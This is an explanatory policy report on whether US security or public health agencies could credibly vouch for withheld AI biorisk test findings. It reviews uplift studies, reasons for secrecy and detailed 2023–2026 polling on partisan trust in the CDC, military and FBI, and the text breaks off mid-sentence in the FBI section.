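# Security Agencies and Public Health Agencies as Trusted Attesters of AI Biorisk Findings, by Party

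## Vouching for AI biorisk findings that cannot be published

AI biorisk is the risk that an AI system helps someone cause harm with a biological agent, such as a virus, bacterium or toxin. The companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test their models for this risk, usually before release. Some governments and independent researchers also run tests. Much of what they learn is made public, but ordinary readers cannot examine the evidence for the rest and can only decide whether to believe someone who has.

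In the United States, a federal agency will often be the one to vouch for AI biorisk findings that cannot be published. The military, the intelligence agencies and the FBI have long dealt with weapons and the people who might use them. The health agencies deal with disease. They include the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks outbreaks, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs and vaccines. Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they trust these two groups, and for some agencies, the party that trusts them more has changed in recent years. An official statement about AI biorisk may therefore persuade one party's voters but not the other's, whatever the evidence behind it.

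### What the tests measure

An AI biorisk finding is the result of testing how much a model would help someone use biology to cause harm. One common test is the human uplift study, in which researchers give the same tasks to people with and without access to a model and compare their performance. In another, experts question the model and grade its answers, using either a fixed list of questions (a benchmark) or questions they choose as they go (red-teaming).

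Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the largest public uplift trial in a working laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modeled a virology workflow. Half could search the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference well within chance. There were signs that AI helped people make progress short of completion. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and a post hoc pooled analysis estimated that AI increased success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with an uncertainty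 range from a modest hindrance (0.74) to a large gain (2.62).

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported a trial in which novices worked on problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four task sets with expert scores.

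These results are reasonably compatible, since knowing what to do is a different skill from doing it by hand. But an official who had seen only Zhang's data could truthfully announce that AI substantially helps novices with biology, while one who had seen only the main result from Hong and colleagues could truthfully announce that it does not. Anyone can read both papers and work out why the announcements differ, but when a result is withheld, the public has only the one-sentence announcement.

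Neither trial covers the strongest models of late 2026. For those models, the public relies largely on the developers' own judgements. Anthropic, for example, concluded that its Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The company held that view "with some uncertainty".

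### Why some findings stay secret

The most obvious reason not to publish is danger, because a full account of where a model succeeds, which questions drew out the best answers and which safeguards failed would help someone trying to misuse it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests, accept that developers must sometimes leave such details out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports against that standard and found all of them weaker on sample test material and on the detailed conditions of testing. Either caution or haste could explain this, and outsiders cannot tell which. McCaslin and colleagues describe in-house teams and outside testers working under intense time pressure to meet commercial release dates.

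Classification is the government's legal system for restricting information whose release could harm national security. Only people with a clearance and a work-related need may see that information. A biological test can fall under these rules because a tester may have to compare a model's answer about a weapon with the government's secret knowledge of weapons to judge whether the answer is right. Nextgov (2026) reported in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* that the Commerce Department's testing center would examine the three companies' models in classified environments. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news summary of the same announcement, the tests were to cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons.

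Commercial secrecy can also keep findings from being published. A company may not want competitors to learn about an unreleased model or how its safeguards work, and it can require outsiders to agree to confidentiality before giving them access. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. McCaslin and colleagues point out that even a very detailed report may not let others repeat the work, because the developer may have used a private version of the model or a private test.

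A *withheld finding* is a result that someone keeps from the public because it is hazardous, commercially secret or classified, and a single result can be all three. Secrecy about a hazard protects the public, commercial secrecy protects the company, and classification can protect officials from embarrassment as well as protect genuine secrets. An outsider usually cannot tell which motive applies. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions testing and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Neither company could plausibly have said that its data were too dangerous to publish. An AI developer can sometimes plausibly say this, which is convenient for the developer even when it is true.

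### What an attester needs

An *attester* is a body that has seen evidence the public cannot see and states publicly what that evidence shows. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave sensitive details out of its report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement alongside its own.

An attester must both see the unpublished evidence and vouch for the findings publicly. A reviewer who works only from published material is a commentator, however expert. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.1 based only on public evidence, is useful commentary. A body that sees everything and stays silent is not an attester either. By November 2026 the Commerce Department's center had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center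 for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

An attester needs enough access to the evidence to judge the risk. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a model tested only with its safeguards on can look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses them. An attester who has seen only the guarded version can honestly report a reassuring result that misses this danger. Federal testing in the United States is voluntary, so access depends on the developer's consent.

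An attester must be competent to judge the evidence it sees. For AI biorisk, that requires people who know the biology, people who know how weapons programs have succeeded and failed, and people who can tell a strong experiment from a weak one. MCNAIR objected that Anthropic's determination relied on tests that may have involved fewer than ten human experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. A layperson is badly placed to decide whether a panel that small can support the conclusion.

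Independence is harder to secure, because both developers and governments have a stake in the findings. Developers want to release their models, while governments want their domestic industry to flourish and also want to look vigilant. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the Commerce Department's center had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the center's findings on matters such as bioweapons could be altered or toned down in deference to the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and money. An attester without political backing may lack the means to run tests.

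Finally, the audience has to trust the attester. An agency could have the access, competence and independence to deserve belief and still find that half the country dismisses its warning. An agency that lacks all three could still reassure people who should not be reassured. The public can rarely inspect an agency's access or expertise, so people rely on what they already think of the agency, which in the United States often depends on their party. The rest of this report is about the audience's trust.

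### The security agencies and the health agencies

The *security agencies* are the military, the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025), the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The *health agencies* are the CDC, the FDA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and their parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). None of them was created to test AI models, but nearly all have some responsibility for biological threats.

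| Agency | Work on biological threats |
|---|---|
| Defense Department | Protects troops against biological weapons; runs an Army research institute for dangerous infectious diseases |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Gathers and analyzes intelligence on foreign weapons programs |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts foreign communications, some of which may bear on weapons; has no public role in biology |
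| FBI | Leads criminal investigations of biological attacks |
| Department of Homeland Security | Assesses which agents threaten the country; set up air monitoring for them in major cities |
| CDC | Tracks outbreaks and identifies their causes; helps regulate the laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents |
| FDA | Reviews vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, and can authorize them in an emergency |
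| NIH | Pays for and conducts research on infectious disease |
| HHS | Declares public health emergencies and leads the federal medical response |

Responding to a biological attack takes both security and public health work. After someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and senators in 2001, killing five people, the CDC traced the infections while the FBI searched for the sender. Assessing AI biorisk divides in much the same way. Security agencies are the ones to assess who would want to misuse a model and whether they could get the materials. Health agencies are better placed to judge whether the model's biology is sound and what an outbreak would do. Neither group has all the expertise an attester needs, though the Defense Department, which has its own infectious-disease laboratories, comes closer than most.

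The law gives neither group much protection from the White House. The president nominates the heads of all nine bodies in the table, the Senate confirms them, and the president can dismiss them. Congress gave the FBI director a ten-year term as a buffer against politics, but President Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. In April 2025 Trump removed the head of the NSA, General Timothy Haugh, and that August he dismissed the CDC director, Susan Monarez, about a month after the Senate had confirmed her. The CDC then went almost a year without a full-time leader (Cameron, 2026, *Trump CDC pick Erica Schwartz confirmed*). Trump nominated Schwartz, a former deputy surgeon general, in April 2026, and the Senate confirmed her on August 5 (ABC News, 2026, *Senate votes to confirm Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director*). Legal independence therefore probably doesn't explain any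 difference in how Republicans and Democrats see the two groups.

### Messenger, frame and procedure

Officials and commentators often propose treating AI biorisk "as a national-security matter". The phrase covers three changes that can be made separately. The first is to the *messenger*, the person or body that delivers the claim. For example, a general or an intelligence chief might speak instead of a doctor. The second is to the *frame*, the way the harm is described. A *national-security frame* presents a problem as a threat from enemies or weapons rather than a threat to health. The third is to the *procedure*, the rules about who runs the tests, who sees the results and what the public learns.

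All three appear together in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), an order on advanced AI that President Trump signed on June 2. Its opening section describes advanced AI as a source of "new national security considerations". It has the NSA director decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The assessments behind that decision come from a classified benchmarking process, and agencies share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Nondisclosure requirements apply when developers volunteer a model for early government access. The order concerns cyber capabilities and does not mention biology, so it does not settle who would vouch for a biorisk finding. The Congressional Research Service saw it as part of a continuing shift of federal attention from AI safety toward AI security.

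Security framing, secret procedures and a security agency as messenger do not always go together. When the Commerce Department announced its May 2026 agreements with developers, the testing center's director, Chris Fall, spoke of frontier AI's "national security implications", and the tests were to take place in classified environments. Yet the center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body best known for weights and measures. Three weeks after the order, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) asked for a security messenger with less secrecy. Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work alongside the Commerce Department's center, but he also asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". A CDC director could likewise describe a model as a weapons threat at an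 open press conference, which would change only the frame.

The secrecy also covers testing procedures, not just findings. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the public still had not seen it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Someone who accepts that a dangerous result must stay secret could still reasonably ask to see the rules of the test, because danger is a much weaker reason to withhold them.

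Separating the effects of the messenger, the framing and the secrecy matters because they could push belief in opposite directions. A trusted general might make a warning more credible to some listeners, while the secrecy around it makes it less credible. A survey question about "classified national-security testing by the NSA" would record only the net effect, which could be near zero even if the separate effects were large. Experiments can measure the messenger's effect by changing only the speaker, or the frame's effect by changing only how the threat is worded, but neither would show much about whether people will believe a finding when nobody will show them the evidence.

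## How surveys measure trust in an agency

Pollsters usually ask Americans one of four things about a federal agency: how good a job it does, whether they like it, how much confidence they have in it, or whether they trust what it tells them. These questions measure different things, though news stories tend to call them all "trust". In 2026, even which party trusts the CDC more depends on the survey. Democrats led by 12 points in one January poll, and Republicans led by 33 points in another poll two months later.

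The *partisan gap* is the difference in percentage points between Republicans' and Democrats' answers to the same question. Gaps from different surveys are hard to compare unless the reader knows what each pollster asked and whom they surveyed.

### Job ratings and favorability

A *job rating*, the measure the polling company Gallup uses for federal agencies, is the share of people who say an agency is doing an excellent or good job. Government Executive's *Which agencies do Americans think are doing a good job?* lists the four answers Gallup offers as "excellent, good, only fair or poor". An answer of "only fair" therefore counts as not positive, just as "poor" does. In September 2026, 26% of adults gave the CDC a positive job rating and 44% called its work poor, according to Adkins (2026), *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*, on the news site Axios. Most of the remaining 30%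 or so must have answered "only fair".

*Favorability* is the share of people with a favorable opinion of an agency. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, asks people whether they view an agency favorably or unfavorably and lets them answer "not sure". *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026), published on October 26, gives Pew's latest results, from a survey of 5,062 adults between September 28 and October 4. Of those surveyed, 47% viewed the CDC favorably, 39% viewed it unfavorably and 14% were not sure.

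Gallup finished interviewing less than two weeks before Pew began, so a real change in opinion is unlikely to explain a 21-point difference. Gallup's "poor" and Pew's "unfavorable" shares are fairly close, at 44% and 39%. Most of the difference seems to come from people with lukewarm opinions. Gallup leaves them out of the positive share, but many of them tell Pew that their opinion is favorable.

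Neither measure shows why people answer as they do. A Democrat who calls the CDC's work poor in 2026 may think its leaders are wrecking it and still believe its count of measles cases. A Republican who rates the FBI highly may be thinking of arrests. Job ratings are especially hard to interpret for the intelligence agencies, because few people can see their work and doing it well sometimes involves deceiving others. Someone could think the NSA is excellent at spying and doubt its press releases for that reason.

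General mood also affects the answers. *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that Gallup's ratings of most Cabinet departments fell between 2025 and 2026, with Defense, State and Justice at new lows. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that approval of President Trump was down to 30% in the survey that produced Pew's agency figures. When most departments' ratings fall together, some of the decline probably reflects opinion of the administration.

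Two agencies with similar favorability can differ in how many people view them unfavorably, because some people answer "not sure." In Pew's survey, 42% of people viewed the State Department favorably and 33% unfavorably, while 43% viewed the Department of Homeland Security favorably and 42% unfavorably. Many more people were unsure about the State Department. An agency that works mostly in secret would probably draw many "not sure" answers, so its favorability alone would be a poor guide to how many people would resist its claims.

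### Confidence in an institution

Gallup separately asks each year how much confidence people have in institutions such as the military, the Supreme Court and the press. The answers run from "a great deal" through "quite a lot" and "some" to "very little", and Gallup usually reports the top two together. The Ronald Reagan Institute, which commissions an annual survey on defense, asks about trust and confidence in the military and usually leads with the share who answer "a great deal". Gallup's headline figure can therefore be well above the Institute's even when public opinion is the same.

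Confidence in an institution sounds closer to believing it than a job rating does, but survey questions about confidence don't specify what people are confident the institution will do. Someone can be sure that the military would win a war and still doubt what generals say about how the war is going.

KFF (2026), a nonprofit that researches health policy, avoided this problem in a January poll of 1,426 adults by asking about specific tasks. The table shows the share of respondents with "a lot" or "some" confidence in federal health agencies such as the CDC and FDA to carry out each task.

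| Task | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure that approved vaccines are safe and effective | 46% | 55% | 45% |
| Make recommendations about childhood vaccine schedules | 44% | 51% | 40% |
| Base decisions on science rather than officials' personal views | 38% | 44% | 40% |
| Act independently, without outside interference | 34% | 41% | 33% |

The last two tasks are the most relevant to attestation, since they concern whether an agency would report its evidence honestly. Respondents also had the least confidence in the agencies on these two. Even most Democrats doubted that the agencies put science ahead of officials' own views.

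People may also separate an agency's staff from its leaders. In February 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,650 adults how confident they were that the CDC, FDA and NIH provide trustworthy health information. Between 60% and 62% had confidence in each agency. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year*, 67% had confidence in the agencies' career scientists and only 43% in their leaders. People might therefore respond differently to a warning about an AI model from a CDC virologist than to the same warning from the agency's director. Respondents to a question about "the CDC" have to decide for themselves whether to picture its staff or its leaders.

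### Trust in what an agency tells people

The survey questions that come closest to measuring whether people believe an agency are about its information or advice. KFF asks how much people trust the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines, and it counts "a great deal" and "a fair amount" as trust. *One Year In* (2026), a poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health with the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, measured trust in the CDC's recommendations to improve health. It counted "a great deal" and "somewhat" as trust.

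These answers can differ widely from job ratings. In September 2025, KFF found that 64% of Democrats trusted the CDC's vaccine information, while Gallup found that 34% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents thought the agency was doing an excellent or good job. Some of the difference comes from how the polls define Democrats, but much of it must come from people who thought little of the CDC's performance and still trusted its vaccine information.

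Questions about information also have a weakness, because the answers depend on the subject. KFF compared its January 2026 figures with a 2020 poll in which 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC. The earlier question was about the coronavirus and the later one about vaccines, so part of the drop may reflect the change of subject. Trust in the CDC on vaccines may likewise be a poor guide to trust in the CDC on whether a chatbot could help someone carry out a biological attack.

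People can accept an agency's account of a disease but reject its advice, because advice also involves a judgement about which risks are worth taking. An AI biorisk finding is mostly a factual claim, so the KFF question is closer in form. But people who doubt a claim about vaccines can ask their doctor or look up the trials, whereas they would have only the agency's word for a withheld finding.

### Four readings of the CDC in 2026

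The KFF, Harvard, Gallup and Pew polls all measured opinion of the CDC within nine months of one another. The Pew figure is for all adults combined.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | People asked | Measure | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Party ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, January 13–20 | 1,426 | Trust in its vaccine information | 47% | 55% | 43% | Democrats by 12 |
| Harvard and de Beaumont, March 19–April 1 | 2,205 | Trust in its health recommendations | 50% | 34% | 67% | Republicans by 33 |
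| Gallup, September 1–17 | About 600 of a sample of 1,000 | Excellent or good job rating | 26% | 20% | 32% | Republicans by 12 |
| Pew, September 28–October 4 | 5,062 | Favorable opinion | 47% | – | – | – |

KFF and Harvard found similar overall trust in the CDC, at 47% and 50%, but disagree about which party trusts it more. Harvard and Gallup agree about which party views the agency more favorably, but report very different shares. In Harvard's survey, two-thirds of Republicans trusted the CDC's recommendations, while in Gallup's, one-third thought it was doing a good job.

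A poll interviews a sample, and another sample drawn the same way would give slightly different answers. This *sampling error* is larger for each party than for the whole sample because each party has fewer respondents. It is larger still for the gap between two parties because both parties' figures are uncertain.

Gallup's 12-point gap between Republicans (32%) and Democrats (20%) has a margin of error of about 7 points either way at 95% confidence, if about 270 of the 600 people were on each side. The standard error of each share is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of people on that side. That gives about 2.8 points for Republicans and 2.4 for Democrats. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.7 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin.

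That calculation counts everyone's answer equally. Pollsters *weight* their samples, giving more influence to people from underrepresented groups, which makes the results less precise. Gallup states a margin of 4 points for its full sample of 1,000, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 3.1. Widening the margin on the gap in the same proportion brings it to about 9 points, so Republicans were probably ahead, by somewhere between about 3 and 21 points.

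KFF's margins of error account for weighting. They are 6 points each for its 473 Democrats and 367 Republicans, so the margin on its 12-point gap between the parties is 8 or 9 points. The Harvard poll's stated margin of 2 points for 2,205 people is about what a simple random sample would have, so it seems to leave out weighting. Even a generous correction for this would be far too small to explain the difference between the Harvard poll's 33-point Republican lead and KFF's 12-point Democratic lead.

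**Leaners.** Many Americans call themselves independents but, if asked again, say they lean toward one party. Pollsters call these people leaners. Harvard, Gallup and Pew count them with the party they lean toward, while KFF's January figures for Democrats and Republicans include only people who chose the party outright. KFF found that 27% of adults called themselves Democrats and 28% Republicans. Adding leaners raised those shares to 42% and 40%.

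The treatment of leaners can't explain the difference between KFF's and Harvard's results. Even if no Democratic leaner in KFF's poll trusted the CDC, the figure for Democrats and leaners together would be about 35%, slightly above Harvard's 34%. Even if every Republican leaner trusted it, the Republican figure would be only about 60%, short of Harvard's 67%. Both assumptions are very unrealistic, since 46% of all independents trusted the CDC.

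Leaners matter more for comparisons over time, because the number of people in each group changes from poll to poll. Independents who leaned to neither party and people KFF could not place together made up 18% of adults in KFF's January poll and 25% in its May poll. Some of the difference may be because KFF drew a new sample from postal addresses in May, while most of the January sample came from a standing panel. A party's trust in an agency can also rise without anyone changing their mind, if people who distrust the agency stop identifying with the party.

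**Telephone and online polling.** Gallup interviewed people by telephone. The other three polls collected most answers online and some by telephone, largely from *panels* of people who had agreed to take surveys regularly. Pollsters recruit these panels at random, mainly by writing to a sample of home addresses, so people cannot sign themselves up.

Kiley and Cerda (2025), in *Republicans’ Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound*, explain why Pew does not directly compare its recent online results with its telephone polls from 2020 and earlier. Online respondents see "not sure" on the screen, whereas telephone respondents had to volunteer that they had no opinion. People also sometimes answer the same question differently by telephone than online (a *mode effect*), partly because they tend to give a live interviewer more polite answers.

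Both differences would tend to raise Gallup's positive figure, because fewer people would avoid answering and more would give polite answers. Gallup's figure was the lowest of the four, so telephone interviewing is unlikely to be the cause. A better explanation is the demanding scale, with "only fair" not counted as positive.

Differences in sampling also don't explain why KFF and Harvard disagree. Harvard's respondents and 1,028 of KFF's 1,426 came from the Opinion Panel run by the survey company SSRS. KFF reached the others through prepaid cell phone numbers. Both organizations weighted their samples by party identification.

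The margins of error in these polls do not account for differences between people who take part and people who don't. In Pew's August 2025 survey, 94% of invited panel members took part, but the response rate was 3% after counting people who had declined to join the panel or had left it. People who distrust federal agencies may be less willing to join a survey panel. Weighting by party and education corrects for this only partly, because the Republicans who respond still have to represent distrustful Republicans who don't. KFF and Harvard also weight by civic engagement, which probably helps.

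**Timing.** The KFF and Harvard polls were taken two months apart, while opinion was changing quickly. KFF's figure for Democrats had fallen nine points between September and January, and it may well have fallen further by late March. But for timing to explain the whole disagreement, the figure for Democrats would have had to fall 21 points in those two months while the figure for Republicans rose 24, with the two changes almost cancelling out.

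Timing is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two surveys among Republicans. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health had already found in March 2025 that 63% of Republicans trusted the CDC's recommendations, while KFF's figure was about four in ten in September 2023, September 2025 and January 2026. Republicans' trust has been over 20 points higher on Harvard's question than on KFF's, both before and after the supposed change. Timing may account for some of the difference among Democrats. KFF reported that the public's overall trust in the CDC as a source of health information held steady in the six months to July, but opposite movements by the two parties could have cancelled out in that figure.

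The change in the question's subject probably explains much of the Republican difference. Republicans' doubts are strongest about vaccines. In KFF's January poll, 28% of Republicans were confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children, compared with 79% of Democrats. When asked about health recommendations in general, Republicans can think of advice they like. In the Harvard poll, 83% of them supported the government's new food pyramid. The CDC didn't produce the pyramid, but it is the sort of federal health advice that may have come to mind.

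The word "recommendations" may have mattered more for Democrats. Changes that began in October 2025 and continued in January cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Some Democrats may have rejected the new advice while still trusting the agency's information. In the Harvard poll, 86% of Democrats disapproved of what federal health agencies had done over the past year.

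But when KFF asked in January about confidence in the agencies to make recommendations on childhood vaccines, Democrats were still 11 points ahead, almost the same as their lead on vaccine information. So the word "recommendations" alone did not reverse the gap in KFF's poll. The sharp fall among Democrats in the Harvard poll probably combines a real decline with an effect of the different wording, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

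An AI biorisk finding would be a factual claim, like the vaccine information KFF asked about, but on a different subject. The KFF and Harvard polls lead to opposite predictions about which party would believe the CDC about it.

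## Partisan trust in the military, the intelligence agencies and the FBI

Republicans have much more confidence in the military than Democrats do. In 2025 they also gave higher job ratings than Democrats did to the Defense Department, the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. In September 2023, Democrats rated all four agencies more highly.

The table gives each agency's job rating among all adults. The figures come from Gallup polls conducted on September 1–23 (Gallup, 2023), September 3–15 (Gallup, 2024) and September 2–16 (Gallup, *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen*, 2025).

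| Agency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Party ahead in 2023 | Party ahead in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 53% | 50% | 48% | Democrats | Republicans by 48 (74% to 26%) |
| FBI | 46% | 41% | 36–42% | Democrats by 44 | Republicans by 28 (51% to 23%) |
| CIA | 46% | 40% | About 30% | Democrats | Republicans by about 20 at most |
| Homeland Security | 42% | 32% | 42% | Democrats | Republicans by 59 (73% to 14%) |

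The Defense Department and Homeland Security had about the same overall ratings in 2025 as in 2023, but the party that rated them more favorably had changed. An agency's overall rating is therefore a poor guide to who would listen to it.

### The military

Gallup's question about confidence in institutions provides the longest record. In June 2001, 66% of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the military. That share rose to 79% in June 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and to 82% in June 2003, three months after the invasion of Iraq. It fell to 69% in 2007, returned to 82% in 2009 and stayed between 72% and 78% from 2010 to 2020. It then fell to 60% in 2023 and has hardly moved since. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,001 adults on June 1–15, put it at 61%.

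That 61% combines 88% of Republicans, 61% of independents and 42% of Democrats. No Republican in the sample answered "very little". Of the 17 institutions Gallup asked about, Republicans had the most confidence in the military, while Democrats ranked it third, behind small business and higher education. The partisan gap of 46 points in 2026 was the second widest on the list, after the presidency (70 points) and about level with the police (44 points), although the military is often described as standing above party.

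The table shows how the share of each party with "a great deal" of confidence in the military has changed in the Reagan Institute's annual survey. The figures through 2025 come from the institute's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025), which questioned 2,507 adults by telephone or online between October 23 and November 3. The 2026 figures come from Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Confidence In U.S. Military Declines Amid Iran Conflict* (2026), a radio station's summary of national coverage of the November 4–12 survey.

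| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Republican lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 70% | 87% | 59% | 66% | 28 |
| October 2019 | 63% | 76% | 50% | 59% | 26 |
| February 2021 | 56% | 70% | 48% | 47% | 22 |
| November 2021 | 45% | 53% | 42% | 38% | 11 |
| November 2022 | 48% | 51% | High 40s (estimate) | 42% | Small |
| November 2023 | 46% | 48% | High 40s (estimate) | 41% | Small |
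| November 2024 | 51% | 56% | 47% | 45% | 9 |
| November 2025 | 49% | 67% | 33% | 42% | 34 |
| November 2026 | 41% | 58% | 30% | – | 28 |

The two estimates follow from the other figures. Given the results for Republicans and independents in 2022 and 2023, the overall figures could have been 48% and 46% only if Democrats were close behind Republicans or level with them.

Republicans' and Democrats' confidence each fell by 29 points between 2018 and 2026, leaving the Republican lead unchanged. In between, the lead nearly vanished and then grew to 34 points because the parties lost confidence at different times.

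Confidence in the military first fell in both parties at once, dropping 11 points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats between November 2018 and October 2019, while President Trump was in office. The steepest Republican fall came between February and November 2021, from 70% to 53%. The change of president alone doesn't explain that fall, because President Biden had taken office a few weeks before the February survey. The withdrawal from Afghanistan, which ended in August 2021 with the Taliban in control of the country, fits the timing better. RealClearPolling's *Hegseth Plan To Refocus Army Near Home Popular, Appetite for Intervention Persists* also mentions criticism of recruiting advertisements aimed at specific diversity groups. By 2023 fewer than half of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in the military.

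Trump's return to office in 2025 moved Republican and Democratic confidence in the military in opposite directions. Republican confidence rose 11 points in a year and Democratic confidence fell 14, while the overall figure slipped by only 2. Rachel Hoff, the Institute's policy director, said in *Americans’ Confidence in Military Lowest Since 2018 As Support Grows For NATO* (2025) that the flat trend was "masking some partisan division". By then, Democrats were complaining about politicization. RealClearPolling mentions the firing of senior officers, including General C. Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and a second strike on a boat suspected of carrying drugs from Venezuela. Domestic deployments divided the parties even more sharply. In the 2025 Reagan survey, 85% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats approved of directing the National Guard to support local police.

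In 2026 confidence fell 9 points among Republicans, to 58%, and 3 points among Democrats, to 30%. The Democratic decline is small enough to be sampling error. If Republicans were about 40% of the sample and Democrats about 35%, which fits the 2025 results, their declines would account for between 4 and 5 points of the overall 8-point loss. Independents probably supplied most of the rest, although some of it may come from people who stopped calling themselves Republicans.

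The war with Iran is the obvious possible cause. Newsradio WFLA Orlando reported that approval of the war fell from 54% in June to 45% in November, and that 54% of respondents said Trump's performance as commander in chief had lowered their confidence in the military. Among Republicans, 86% of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement supported military action against Iran, compared with 51% of the others. Non-MAGA Republicans already had less confidence in the military in 2025 (57%, against 71% of MAGA Republicans). They may have accounted for much of the Republican decline in 2026, but the timing and the split over the war are only circumstantial evidence.

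Seck (2026), in *America’s trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*, reported for Military Times that trust had fallen to its lowest point in the eight years of the Reagan Institute's survey. The military was still the most trusted institution in that survey (*2026 Reagan National Defense Survey*, 2026). Gallup's June figure was only 1 point lower than a year before. The two surveys were five months apart, and the Reagan measure is more sensitive to mild disappointment. Gallup's figure combines "a great deal" and "quite a lot", so it doesn't change when someone moves from the first to the second.

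Few survey questions about the military bear directly on whether it would report evidence honestly. The closest, in the Reagan survey, is about how confident people are that the military will "act in a professional and nonpolitical manner". In 2025, 38% had a great deal of confidence in that, compared with 54% in its ability to keep the country safe. Both figures fell in 2026. Trust in a general who vouched for a withheld finding would depend on people's confidence that the military stays out of politics.

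Job ratings of the Defense Department have followed a different path from confidence in the military. In 2023, when the parties were nearly level on the Reagan question, Democrats rated the department's work higher than Republicans did. According to Gallup's *Government Agency Ratings Remain Largely Negative* (2023), at least half of Democrats rated it positively, while the Postal Service was the only agency that a majority of Republicans rated positively. In 2024 no agency had a positive rating from a majority of Republicans. In 2025, 74% of Republicans approved of the Defense Department's work, the highest Republican rating among those Gallup highlighted.

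People probably associate the department's name more with its leaders than with soldiers. If so, a statement from the defense secretary would divide the parties more than the same statement from an officer in uniform.

The Republican recovery seems to have weakened in 2026. Jones reported that the department's overall rating hit a new low that September, so it must have been below the 48% of 2025. *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026), which covers the same Gallup survey, describes falling Republican support across the Cabinet agencies. Democratic ratings had less room to fall, since only 26% of Democrats rated the department positively in 2025. Together with the Reagan results, this suggests that Republicans had begun to lose some confidence in a defense establishment run by their own party.

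### The FBI

Among the security agencies, the FBI has had the sharpest reversals in partisan trust. In early 2018 two-thirds of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, viewed it favorably, according to the Pew Research Center's *Most Express Favorable Opinions of Several Federal Agencies, Including the FBI* (2018), though Republican opinion had slipped since early 2017. Gallup also dates the start of the Republican decline to 2017 and links it to the FBI's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. FBI director James Comey was leading that investigation when Trump dismissed him in May 2017.

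By September 2019, Republican opinion of the FBI had rebounded from its early decline, according to a Pew report reposted by the website beSpacific. Pew's survey of 2,004 adults that month found that majorities of both parties viewed the FBI favorably. If Republican opinion had stayed at that level, the dispute over the Russia investigation would look temporary.

After Biden took office, Republicans turned much more strongly against the FBI. Gallup found that Republicans rated most agencies higher than Democrats did in 2019, while Democrats rated most agencies higher in 2021. Federal Times' *Public warms to FBI, CIA, remains cool to other agencies, Gallup says* reported that the public's view of the FBI improved a little in 2022. But by September 2023, the partisan gap in positive ratings of the FBI had reached 44 points. Since 46% of all adults rated the FBI positively, that gap implies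 that about two-thirds of Democrats and about a quarter of Republicans did so.

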